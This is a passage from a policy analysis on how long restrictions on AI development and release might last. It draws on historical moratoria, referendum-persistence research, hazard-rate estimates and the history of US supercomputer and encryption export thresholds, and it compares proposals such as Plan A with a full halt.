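2. Training keeps getting cheaper. Barnett estimated that human-level AI might eventually need only about 10^24 calculations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. An 11-fold rise in chip prices would buy about a decade on Barnett's figures, and probably less on the cost estimates given earlier.
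3. Small teams produce much of the progress in algorithms and publish it freely. Enforcers would have to police research papers and conversations as well as data centers.
4. Some countries would refuse to join, so the others would have to coerce them, possibly by war.

Barnett concluded that holding a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and called this conclusion uncertain.

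Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI policy, replied that people and states would almost certainly end a pause before they accepted a worldwide tyranny. If so, the four premises mainly imply that a long ban would fail. Barnett answered that the argument works whether it is read as a claim about a ban's feasibility or about the harm it would do. A forecast of duration depends on feasibility, and on that reading a ban could still last 20 years before cheap training undermined it. The argument also has little bearing on a moving limit. A government can enforce one at a handful of companies without restricting anyone's research, as long as it is willing to stop restricting each capability when open-weight developers reach it.

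### Technologies that societies stopped

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied cases where societies declined to use a technology, thinks Barnett's conclusion ignores how ordinary such restraint has been. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, kept adding requirements until new nuclear plants were unprofitable, without the country becoming a police state. Builders broke ground at the Shearon Harris plant in 1978, and the United States did not complete a plant begun after that until 2023. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission had projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of US electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed near 20% since the late 1980s.

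The American rules also seem to have slowed nuclear research in countries where they didn't apply. One of China's recent reactors follows a German design that ran from 1967 to 1988, and another follows an American experiment from the 1960s. Heninger's explanation is that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few places, which take a long time to build up. When regulation shuts one of them down, the work usually doesn't move abroad. Copying an existing technology is far easier than inventing one, so Heninger expects rules to be much better at preventing an invention than at preventing its spread.

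By Heninger's reasoning, a fixed release limit would be harder to maintain than a ban on training beyond the frontier, because it is meant to stop the spread of something that already exists rather than prevent an invention. The training ban also has better precedents.

Heninger also disputes the trends in Barnett's second premise. Algorithms have improved quickly because AI has attracted so much money and talent, and under a long pause both would go elsewhere. The most advanced chips come from a few companies, so regulators could start with those. Heninger concedes that people can do AI research remotely and copy the result as software, which they can't do with a reactor. The Soviet Union also signed treaties against biological weapons but kept developing the weapons, so a ban can appear to hold while a member breaks it. Most of Heninger's evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years, and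 it gives little support to predictions that a pause would last a thousand.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has collected a much longer list of technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned. Countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological "death dust" weapons even though an attempt at a treaty had failed. Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years. Inventors in England avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed the mills.

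Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, since a weapon nobody built leaves little trace. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, when a treaty or a dispute between ministries actually ended it. But the list includes projects that were simply too expensive or not very useful, which can make restraint look more common than it was. It can't supply a base rate, both for this reason and because nobody has counted the technologies that went ahead over the same period.

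Maas also lists conditions that made it easier for one country to hold back alone: a long development path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge of the work, and public dislike of the technology. The first two are missing from AI, where companies earn money from each model while they build the next. Maas therefore treats the record as a reason to be slightly less pessimistic about restraint, but does not claim that restraining AI would be easy or even wise.

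### Bans that supporters expect to end

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on frontier AI development, but they agree with Barnett that it couldn't last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, they expect that researchers will eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that some rogue group will get around the ban. They guess that permanently freezing humanity at its present level would take "draconian control" of what people think and do. They hope a ban would last several decades, and they would use that time to develop biotechnology that makes people much more intelligent. Those people could then build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely.

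*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes a halt that could last for decades, until developers know how to build superintelligence safely. It includes a full draft treaty and a series of smaller steps leading up to it.

Article XV of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* is meant to make leaving the treaty pointless. A departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. This would work only if the remaining members were willing to use force against a state that refused, possibly a nuclear power. Barnett's fourth premise therefore applies to enforcing the treaty itself, and Article XV doesn't answer it.

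Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, questions the first premise, that every country gains by breaking ranks. In his example of two rival countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too, because you would prefer to win and the risk is slightly lower if you do. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so a government that believed these numbers would probably hold back too, without being forced.

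The tax havens in Barnett's example have no such reason for restraint, because low taxes don't endanger the country that sets them. A ban therefore needs less enforcement when governments believe AI is more dangerous. A major government that thinks the risk is 1% whatever it does will still want to rush, and only pressure from others will stop it.

Carlsmith still thinks a halt of several decades would be hard to sustain. Too many groups could develop AI unsafely, a new leader could take a country out of the agreement, and inspectors can't easily verify that nobody is working on algorithms. Carlsmith favors rules that apply again at each new level of capability and let developers proceed once they meet a safety standard. Under such rules, even temporary or incomplete restraint would be worthwhile.

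People who fear AI may also come to want a ban lifted. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of a civilization-ending disaster from other causes, such as war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove those risks, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the danger that much each year for some years, but maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people now alive, favors a delay of a few years at most.

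### Plan A and a full halt

The most detailed proposal for a long restriction is Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies race each other to superintelligence. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

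*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains how the two governments would enforce it. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and large data centers' power use, and expect to find 98.5% of them. All these chips would go to data centers that both sides can inspect. The governments would then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, stopping in the mid-2030s at models about as good as the best human experts. They would use those models to study how to make superintelligence safe.

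Plan A mostly restricts development, since everyone can use the models below the ceiling. But it advises against publishing the weights of frontier models, because a secret project could build on them.

Plan A calls the alternative, a full halt, Plan S. Supporters of a halt disagree about how long it should last. Of the versions of Plan S, Plan A prefers the one that stops progress for at least three to five years and then resumes it slowly.

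| | Plan A | Plan S (full halt) |
|---|---|---|
| Training stronger models | Resumes under a shared ceiling after a pause of about a year | Stops for at least three to five years, or until there is a strong consensus to resume |
| Superintelligence | 2040 in the scenario, later if safety remains unsolved | No set date |
| A secret project | Has to catch up with a frontier that keeps moving | Can overtake a frontier that stands still |
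| What officials must judge | How much progress is safe, again and again | Whether to restart |

Plan A predicts that a halt will break down for reasons that get stronger with time. Agreements between rivals end. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START together lasted about three decades before New START expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The missing 1.5% of chips might be enough for a secret project to reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also improve, and once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous model, inspectors can't realistically find every such computer. Alexander concludes that governments should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

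Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimates a 35–40% chance that a US–China deal would collapse or become badly impaired within five years, with wide error bars. He guesses that the risk is higher under a full halt, because governments would not have the better AI that could help them police the deal.

The treaty record supports a long restriction more than its use here suggests. If START is the model, a restriction on AI could well last for decades. Plan S is also simpler. Its defenders point out that officials would only have to enforce a ban on training, whereas under Plan A they would have to keep deciding which new models are safe, with companies lobbying them each time. One contributor to Plan A thinks heavily restricting the supply of chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if research on algorithms continued.

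Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes the opposite criticism, that Plan A would be unstable. Under the plan, the world's AI computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the burst would be about 5² = 25 times faster than without the deal, and in 2040 about 5⁴ = 625 times faster. Progress that would have taken a year could then take a day, and that speed makes secret cheating more tempting.

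Barnett used the same build-up of chips to argue that governments would be afraid to end a pause. That fear could plausibly lead them to extend it, but the rewards of cheating could also plausibly tempt each government to break it before the others do.

Plan A would keep its limits in force by letting the United States and China destroy each other's computing power. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because by then doing so would destroy most of both economies. Presidents also change, and Nvidia's lobbying has already persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips. Forethought would prefer a halt to chip production while software improves slowly.

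Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the Plan A project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. The plan would allow the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers never solved the safety problem. It could therefore become the open-ended ban that Barnett warned about, though the team would regard that as a success of the safety rules.

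### How long laws survive

A restriction may stay in force because nobody gets around to repealing it. The best evidence comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who traced more than 800 state policies that US voters had narrowly accepted or rejected in referendums since 1900 (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). All the votes were within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which was usually 50%.

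The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. A measure that got 50.5% of the vote was probably about as popular as one that got 49.5%, so if the first is much more likely to be law decades later, the likely cause is that it passed. Freitas-Groff found that passing raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the measures that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The gap narrowed in the first few years or decades as many of the failed measures became law, and then it stopped shrinking.

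Freitas-Groff checked whether the surviving laws were just trivial ones that nobody bothered to repeal. Laws that greatly affected state budgets lasted about as long as others, as did laws that Freitas-Groff judged important. Excluding laws that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger. The effect was similar across subjects and political leanings, and smaller samples of acts of Congress, state legislation and foreign referendums showed much the same pattern.

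Declining public interest is the explanation that best fits the data. A policy reaches the ballot when attention to it is unusually high, and afterward attention returns to normal. Freitas-Groff found no sign that living with a policy led voters to like it.

If AI restrictions behaved like these laws, most would last for decades. But none of the limits imposed in 2026 started with a vote of the public or a legislature, and there are several reasons to think they are more fragile:

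- **Executive and agency orders.** Freitas-Groff cites research in which presidents repealed executive orders even less often than legislatures repeal laws. That research can't show whether a later president would have issued the same order anyway. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic lasted only 18 days, and a president can abandon the voluntary access framework without asking Congress.
- **Company policies.** Freitas-Groff guesses that these last less long than laws, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten their release limits within weeks or months.
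- **Salient issues.** The effect was weaker for measures that directly affected more people or had more news coverage before the campaign. The difference was modest, but public attention to AI may not fade as it does after most referendums, and AI companies have a strong financial reason to keep raising the subject.
- **Rules that politicians can adjust.** Taxes and other matters open to bargaining showed signs of less persistence, because a weaker version often passed after the original failed. An AI access rule has many adjustable parts, such as the length of the delay or the list of approved users.

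Persistence also helps whichever side wins first. In the referendum data, a narrow defeat kept many policies from becoming law for a century. If Congress doesn't pass a restriction while the public is alarmed, the same inertia could keep one from passing later.

The study also measures whether a policy is legally in force, not whether it works. A statute that barred the public from Mythos-level hacking tools could remain law until 2050, even though anyone can already download a comparable model. Freitas-Groff suggests that new technology may end the usefulness of such durable policies sooner than politics does.

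### Why some moratoria ended

Barnett sorted past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that hardened into lasting bans. Five of them differ in ways that matter for AI:

| Moratorium | Outcome | Way to resume | Who wanted to resume | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Lifted | Follow safety rules | Biologists, later companies | Little |
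| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Lifted in 2017 | Pass a government review | Some virologists | Partial |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1958 | Treaty ban from 1963 | None | Weapons designers | Underground tests |
| Human cloning | Lasting bans in many countries | None | Very few people | Other fertility treatments |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | All reactors closed | None | Reactor owners | Coal, gas, wind and solar |

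Recombinant DNA research combines genes from different organisms, and gain-of-function research can make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Scientists or officials halted both while they worked out precautions, and laboratories that met those precautions could then carry on. The lasting bans had no safety requirements that people could meet in order to continue. A scientist couldn't get permission to clone a person by presenting better safety data, and a German utility couldn't keep a reactor running by passing an inspection.

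This difference in the burden of proof fits all five cases. Profit explains less, since German reactor owners had far more money at stake than virologists did, yet only the virologists got the restriction on their work lifted. A substitute seems to help a ban last because fewer people object to the ban. The nuclear powers could give up tests in the atmosphere partly because they could continue underground. Even so, their testing moratorium lapsed before the treaty, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested.

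Barnett's five cases fit what happened to AI limits in 2026, though Barnett chose them as illustrations and they can't prove which feature matters most. The limits on whole models soon ended. They cost companies a great deal of revenue, and better safeguards offered a way to end them. The surviving blocks, on building software attacks and on professional biology, inconvenience few paying customers, many of whom can apply for vetted access. If any current restriction lasts for decades, it will more likely be a narrow block like these than a limit on whole models.

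How long a ban on development lasts depends largely on what developers must show under the law. David Manheim, who argued with Barnett in 2023, wants strong restrictions to remain on any system that isn't "pretty rigorously provably safe". Nobody knows how to provide such a proof for current models, so those restrictions could last indefinitely. Carlsmith warns against standards that high, because delay has risks of its own. A rule that listed specific tests would restrict a system only until it passed them.

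### The odds of lasting 20 years

The hazard rate is the chance that something still in force ends in the coming year. If that chance is h every year, the probability of lasting t years is

**S(t) = (1 − h)^t**

A restriction with a constant yearly chance of ending would have even odds of lasting 20 years if that chance were about 3.4% (1 − 0.5^(1/20) ≈ 0.034). Twenty years is five US presidential terms, and the restriction would need about an 87% chance of lasting through each one.

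| Chance of ending each year | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 3.4% | 71% | 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance that a US–China deal would fail within five years, or 8–10% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the deal would have a 13–18% chance of still working after 20 years. About half of Lifland's risk is that the deal becomes ineffective without formally ending. If only formal collapse counts as failure, the chance of lasting 20 years rises to 41–46%. By comparison, if nearly 80% of the referendum laws were still in force after 100 years, they disappeared at an average rate of only about 0.2% a year.

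A restriction can fail in more than one way, and each one lowers the chance that it lasts. Suppose a ban needs the United States to keep its law, China to keep its own, and inspectors to go on finding secret projects. If each of these has a 50% chance of lasting 20 years and they are independent, the ban has a 12.5% chance of lasting that long. They probably aren't independent, since one country's departure would encourage the other to leave. That correlation makes it more likely that all three last, but the chance still can't exceed 50%.

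The yearly risk that a restriction ends is also unlikely to stay constant. Freitas-Groff found that the effect of a vote fades mostly in the first few decades, so the political risk to a restriction probably falls as it ages. But the technical risk to a ban on development rises as training AI gets cheaper. A ban could therefore be most at risk early on, while opponents are still fighting it, and much later, when small groups can afford to break it.

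Another way to get a number is to assume that a thing's age predicts its remaining life. Suppose we are looking at the restriction at a random moment in its total lifespan, with every moment equally likely. The chance that a restriction of age a lasts at least another t years is then

**a / (a + t)**

The current set of AI limits was eight months (0.67 years) old in early December 2026, so its chance of lasting another 20 years would be 0.67/20.67, or about 3%. By the same rule, it has a 60% chance of ending within a year. If it survives to age five, its chance of lasting 20 more years rises to 20%.

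This is a weak baseline, partly because the answer depends on the start date we choose. If we date the practice of withholding AI models from GPT-2 in February 2019, the rule gives a 28% chance of another 20 years, although companies didn't withhold models continuously over that period. The rule also uses only the restriction's age, leaving out everything else known about it. And people tend to ask how long a policy will last when it is new, rather than at a random moment in its life, so the rule will usually predict too early an end.

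The rule would have been badly wrong about the referendum laws. Eight months after each law took effect, the rule would have given it a 3% chance of lasting another 20 years, but nearly 80% of the narrowly passed measures were in force a century later. The rule would have done much better on the limit on GPT-2. When that limit was eight months old, the rule gave it a 50% chance of ending within another eight months, and OpenAI released the full model a few weeks later.

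## Earlier capability limits: exported computers and encryption

The AI limits of 2026 are too new to show how a capability-based restriction ages, but the US government has for decades used a computer's speed to help decide whether exporting it requires a license. It feared that other countries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and detect submarines.

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly every computer sold to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, explains that this became impossible because factories around the world were making millions of personal computers and a great many dealers were selling them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of these machines and concentrated on supercomputers.

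Almost all supercomputers came from the United States and Japan, which agreed in 1984 to control their export jointly. At first the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest models, which was close to a pure moving limit. Manufacturers complained that decisions under the unpublished agreement seemed arbitrary, and in 1991 the governments replaced the list with a speed threshold.

### How the computer limit worked

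The threshold was set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a machine's MTOPS from its hardware, mainly the speed at which its processors carried out instructions and the length of the numbers they handled. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS could in theory do two billion operations a second. The formula was easy to apply because nobody had to run a program on the machine, but it largely left out memory and the speed of the connections between processors.

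In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted the world's countries into four tiers:

- **Tier 1**, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no license.
- **Tier 2**, which included Latin America and much of Asia and Africa, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3** had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers needed a license above 7,000 MTOPS, and buyers connected with the military or with weapons programs needed one from 2,000.
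- **Tier 4**, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

*Export Controls* (1998), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports that the number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. But exports continued. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 fast computers for tier 3 countries, and only 141 of them required a license.

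The new rules left exporters to work out whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was hard in China, and some machines reached the wrong users. An IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine over 17 computers that reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In response, Congress used a defense law for fiscal year 1998 to require exporters to tell the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Before raising the threshold, the president had to report to Congress on whether other countries sold comparable machines, what military uses the faster machines had, and how those uses would affect US security.

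### Six limits in ten years

The figures often quoted for the threshold mix different limits: 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 2,000 in 1996, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The 1,500 figure came from the agreement with Japan and defined a supercomputer for exports generally. The 2,000 figure applied to military buyers in tier 3 countries, while civilian buyers there were allowed 7,000. From August 2000, a single limit covered both groups.

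The general control list had its own 28,000 MTOPS threshold, which can cause confusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced a rise in this threshold to 190,000 in December 2003, nearly two years after tier 3 buyers had got the higher figure. Below 190,000, exporters no longer had to rely on a special exception, and they needed a license only for embargoed or sanctioned countries.

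*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, provides most of the dates for tracing the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 from 1996 to 2006.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Time until the next change | Product that the limit made room for |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 3½ years | Not stated |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6 months | Eight-processor Pentium computer, 12,251 MTOPS |
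| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 months | Not stated |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 months | Eight-processor computer, 26,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 1 year | Not stated |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 4 years | 32-processor Itanium server, 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year (27^(1/6) ≈ 1.73). For military buyers in the same countries, it started lower, at 2,000, and rose 95-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The quoted series from 1,500 to 190,000 would give a rate between these two that applied to no group of buyers.

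In at least three cases, the government set the new limit to match a product that chip and computer makers were about to sell. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an ordinary office machine could exceed the limit that the 1996 rule had set for a Chinese company.

The six limits lasted 20 months on average, so the government replaced them at a rate of about 0.6 a year. If that rate were constant, any one limit would have well under a 1% chance of lasting a decade. The rate varied, with five of the changes coming within two and a half years, but even the longest-lasting limit lasted only four years.

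The system of limits lasted far longer than any single threshold. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls because no meaningful standard was left, but the defense law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207. In February 2006 President Bush set a new threshold in a new unit, weighted teraflops (GAO, *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*, 2006). By then, Western governments had been restricting exports of computer technology for more than half a century. Presidents could raise the thresholds, but abolishing the controls required a vote in Congress, which helps explain why the controls lasted so much longer than each threshold.

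### The Stanford test

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart wanted to replace bargaining over the threshold with a method that anyone could repeat. They started from three premises: some uses that threaten national security require fast computers, some hostile country has the skill to carry them out, and the computers have features that make them controllable, such as a high price, few buyers or dependence on the manufacturer's engineers. If the first or second premise fails, there is no reason for a limit, and if the third fails, the limit can't work.

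The premises put a floor and a ceiling on the threshold. The floor, U, is the speed of the fastest machine that governments can't control, or of the fastest one that the countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. The ceiling, R, is the lowest speed that the feared use requires. A workable threshold T has to lie between them:

**U < T < R**

A threshold below U would restrict machines that buyers can get anyway, and one above R would allow the export of machines fast enough for the feared use. Once U passes R, no threshold can avoid both problems for that use.

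To find U, Goodman and colleagues looked at computers on open sale. They assumed that a model became uncontrollable two years after its launch, when owners start replacing it and the manufacturer loses track of the old machines. That put U at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995 and 7,600 in 1997. To find R, they asked engineers in defense programs for the smallest computer that would do each job. One group of uses, including the development of acoustic sensors, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including weather forecasts precise enough for military operations, began at about 10,000.

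In 1995, then, any threshold from about 4,200 to 7,000 would have worked. The formula for falling costs also gives the time until this range closes, ln(R/U)/ln(g) years, where g is now the factor by which U grows each year. U rises from 4,200 to 7,600 in two years, so g is about 1.35 and the range below 7,000 would close after 1.7 years, in early 1997. The range below 10,000 would close about 14 months later. The government set its limit for civilian buyers at 7,000 and kept it there until July 1999, more than two years after it should have become obsolete by the study's figures.

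Many uses had stopped justifying the controls before the study began. Better algorithms let engineers do the same job on a slower machine, so R tends to fall while U rises. The study concluded that nobody could still control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon, and that the basic uses in nuclear design and codebreaking no longer justified the controls. But new uses that need more computing power keep appearing, and these could justify keeping the controls. Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, judged the controls still viable but much weaker. They found it increasingly hard to name a use that clearly met all three premises.

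### Linked machines and unexamined uses

Clustering undermined the limits most. It connects many ordinary computers so that they work on one problem together. A technical committee advising the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. In August 2000 the administration set the tier 3 limit at 28,000. A buyer in China or India needed a license to import a 30,000 MTOPS machine, but could assemble a cluster more than twice as powerful from parts that required no license. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective for this reason.

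A cluster cannot fully replace a single fast machine. Scientists at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that clusters are harder to operate than to build. Clusters are also poorly suited to calculations in which processors must constantly exchange data, and ships and aircraft have no room for racks of office computers. The 1995 study estimated that clusters could at least adequately handle about two-thirds of the military research programs it examined. For those programs, U had jumped to 70,000, so the 28,000 limit was pointless. The limit could still do some good for the remaining programs.

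The auditors were just as critical of the decisions to raise the limit. In 1998 GAO faulted the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The study called the cost of tracking them intolerable but didn't estimate it, and its threshold for when a model became too common to track ranged from 200 units to several thousand. GAO also found that tier 3 countries couldn't readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions. The few competitors were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar export rules.

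In 1998, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration said the study's forecast had proved correct because computers above 2,000 MTOPS had become widely available by 1997. But the study had forecast about 7,500 MTOPS for that year, so the bureau had confirmed only a much weaker claim.

Part of this disagreement is about what "uncontrollable" means. Fast processors were widely available largely because the United States let its companies export them. The US government could have restricted the chips too, at a high cost to the industry, so the floor in the Stanford test was partly a result of US policy.

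The auditors also complained that presidents considered only the floor. The 1998 law required presidents to report on all military uses of the machines they were about to release from export controls. The August 2000 report covered 22 uses, although the study it relied on listed 172 at speeds up to 28,000 MTOPS. Military programs were running 47 of these on machines between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one, and the report did not assess how any of the 47 would affect US security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) also objected to raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, because this would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build themselves. GAO later concluded that the executive branch had raised the thresholds several times without adequate justification.

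Both criticisms can be true. The old limits no longer kept computing power from many buyers, and nobody had worked out what the country would lose by raising them. The record therefore shows that governments kept raising the limits, but it can't show that doing so was safe.

A limit below the floor can still be useful. Goodman and colleagues point out that export controls also succeed when they force a rival to spend more money, time and effort than Americans do. A low threshold can also make officials review a sale. That may be why the administration set the 1996 limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, even though anything below 4,000 was beyond control according to its own study. However, officials couldn't explain the figure to the auditors.

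### Encryption

Over the same years the US government limited exports of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It measured capability by the length of the key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion values (2^56) and a 64-bit key has 256 times as many. Longer keys protect customers better and make it harder for intelligence agencies and the police to read messages.

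Arms export law covered most encryption until late 1996, when President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption products to the Commerce Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The department made it easier to export products with key recovery, which lets a third party unlock the data if the authorities have a legal right to it. In 1998 the government let companies export 56-bit products without any plan for key recovery (FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* gives the terms). In September 1999 it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The rules followed in January 2000, and that October the government further simplified exports to 23 countries.

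Software companies and privacy groups had lobbied Congress for looser rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes two bills to spread the use of strong encryption, one of which went through five House committees while the administration still opposed it. When the administration later loosened the rules, it said the new policy would help US companies sell abroad, protect privacy and promote electronic commerce, while still serving law enforcement and national security. It kept the technical review and the ban on sales to countries that the government linked to terrorism.

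The encryption limit went from 56 bits to no maximum in about a year, whereas the computer limit was raised repeatedly. This is probably because computers keep getting faster, so there is always a new level to restrict. A long enough key is already impossible to guess in practice, so once such keys are on sale there is little point in withholding longer ones. A limit on AI could likewise keep moving only if models kept getting more capable.

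### The test applied to AI

For AI, open-weight models set the floor, about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's average. The ceiling is the least capable model that could do the thing people fear. Since that differs from one danger to the next, the test gives several answers:

| Feared use | Best evidence on open-weight models | Is a valid threshold left? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning published Firefox fixes into attacks | GLM-5.3 did it for six releases | No |
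| Taking over a small company network | Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 | No |
| Breaking into AISI's hardest network | Kimi K3.1 Pro failed, GPT-6 Astra succeeded | Yes, for now |
| Helping to make a biological weapon | Disputed, and nobody has fixed the ceiling | Unknown |

Anthropic complained about the June directive that other public models could find the same flaws. In effect, it was saying that the government had set its threshold below the floor. If Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is right about open-weight models, the range of workable thresholds for AISI's hardest network will close in 2027. Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing the computer threshold at least once a year. Because the lag on hacking is four to seven months, an AI threshold could pass the test at one annual review and fail it well before the next.

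The biology row has the same gap that the auditors found in the computer reports. It is fairly easy to track what open-weight models can do, but much harder to establish how capable a model must be before it gives real help with a weapon. Officials who track only what the models can do may release a capability because it is widely available, or withhold it out of caution, without knowing whether it gives that help.

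A single score can mislead for AI too, as MTOPS did for computers. In the summer of 2026, Interconnects noted that the open-weight model Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind only Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. A threshold based on that index would have treated Kimi K3 as nearly equal to US models that scored more than twice as high at building software attacks.

The US government has tried to extend export controls to AI models. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out controls on advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May, so it lasted about four months, as long as the shortest-lived limit on computer exports.

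### Where the comparison breaks down

Powerful computers spread one machine at a time. The Stanford study assumed that a new computer model stayed controllable for about two years, until a second-hand market developed. Anyone can copy an AI model's published weights on the day they come out, so the level of AI capability that can't be controlled rises in sudden jumps, and officials have no similar period in which to prepare.

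The US government also has much less power to keep the floor low for AI than it had for computers. US companies and their partners dominated the world market for fast computers, and allied countries had similar rules, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Both differences suggest that fixed limits on AI won't last as long as the computer limits did.

Closed models are easier to supervise than exported computers. US inspectors could at best confirm that a machine was where the buyer had said it would be. They couldn't confirm what it was calculating, and for years China didn't let them in at all. The developer of a closed model can see what customers ask it to do, which makes a moving limit easier to enforce and therefore easier to keep for a long time.

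Limits on releasing AI face more commercial pressure than the computer export rules did, though. Americans could always buy the fastest computers, and the export rules hurt only foreign buyers and the companies that sold to them. Even in 2004, China received only 3% of US exports of computers and components. A limit on releasing AI keeps a company's best product from most of its customers, including voters in its own country.

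The ceiling can move up as well as down. The computing speed needed to design a given aircraft never rises, but defenders can raise the skill an attacker needs by repairing their software and securing their networks. If that skill level rises faster than open-weight models improve, a range that had closed could open again.

A fast computer was also useless without people who knew what to calculate. According to a Department of Energy study that GAO describes, a computer's value to a nuclear program depended above all on data from real tests, which few countries had. An AI model supplies part of the expertise itself. Dropping an old limit on AI could therefore do more harm than dropping one on computers, and governments may fight longer to keep AI limits.

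## What long-range forecasts of technology risk assume

The officials who raised the limits on computer exports could track how fast computers were getting, but they rarely worked out how much harm faster computers could do. A forecast of harm decades ahead depends on how fast the technology advances and how cheaply it spreads, and also on how many people would misuse it, how well defenders would respond, and whether institutions change.

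For deliberate attacks, a simple formula combines these inputs. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

**A = N × m × s**

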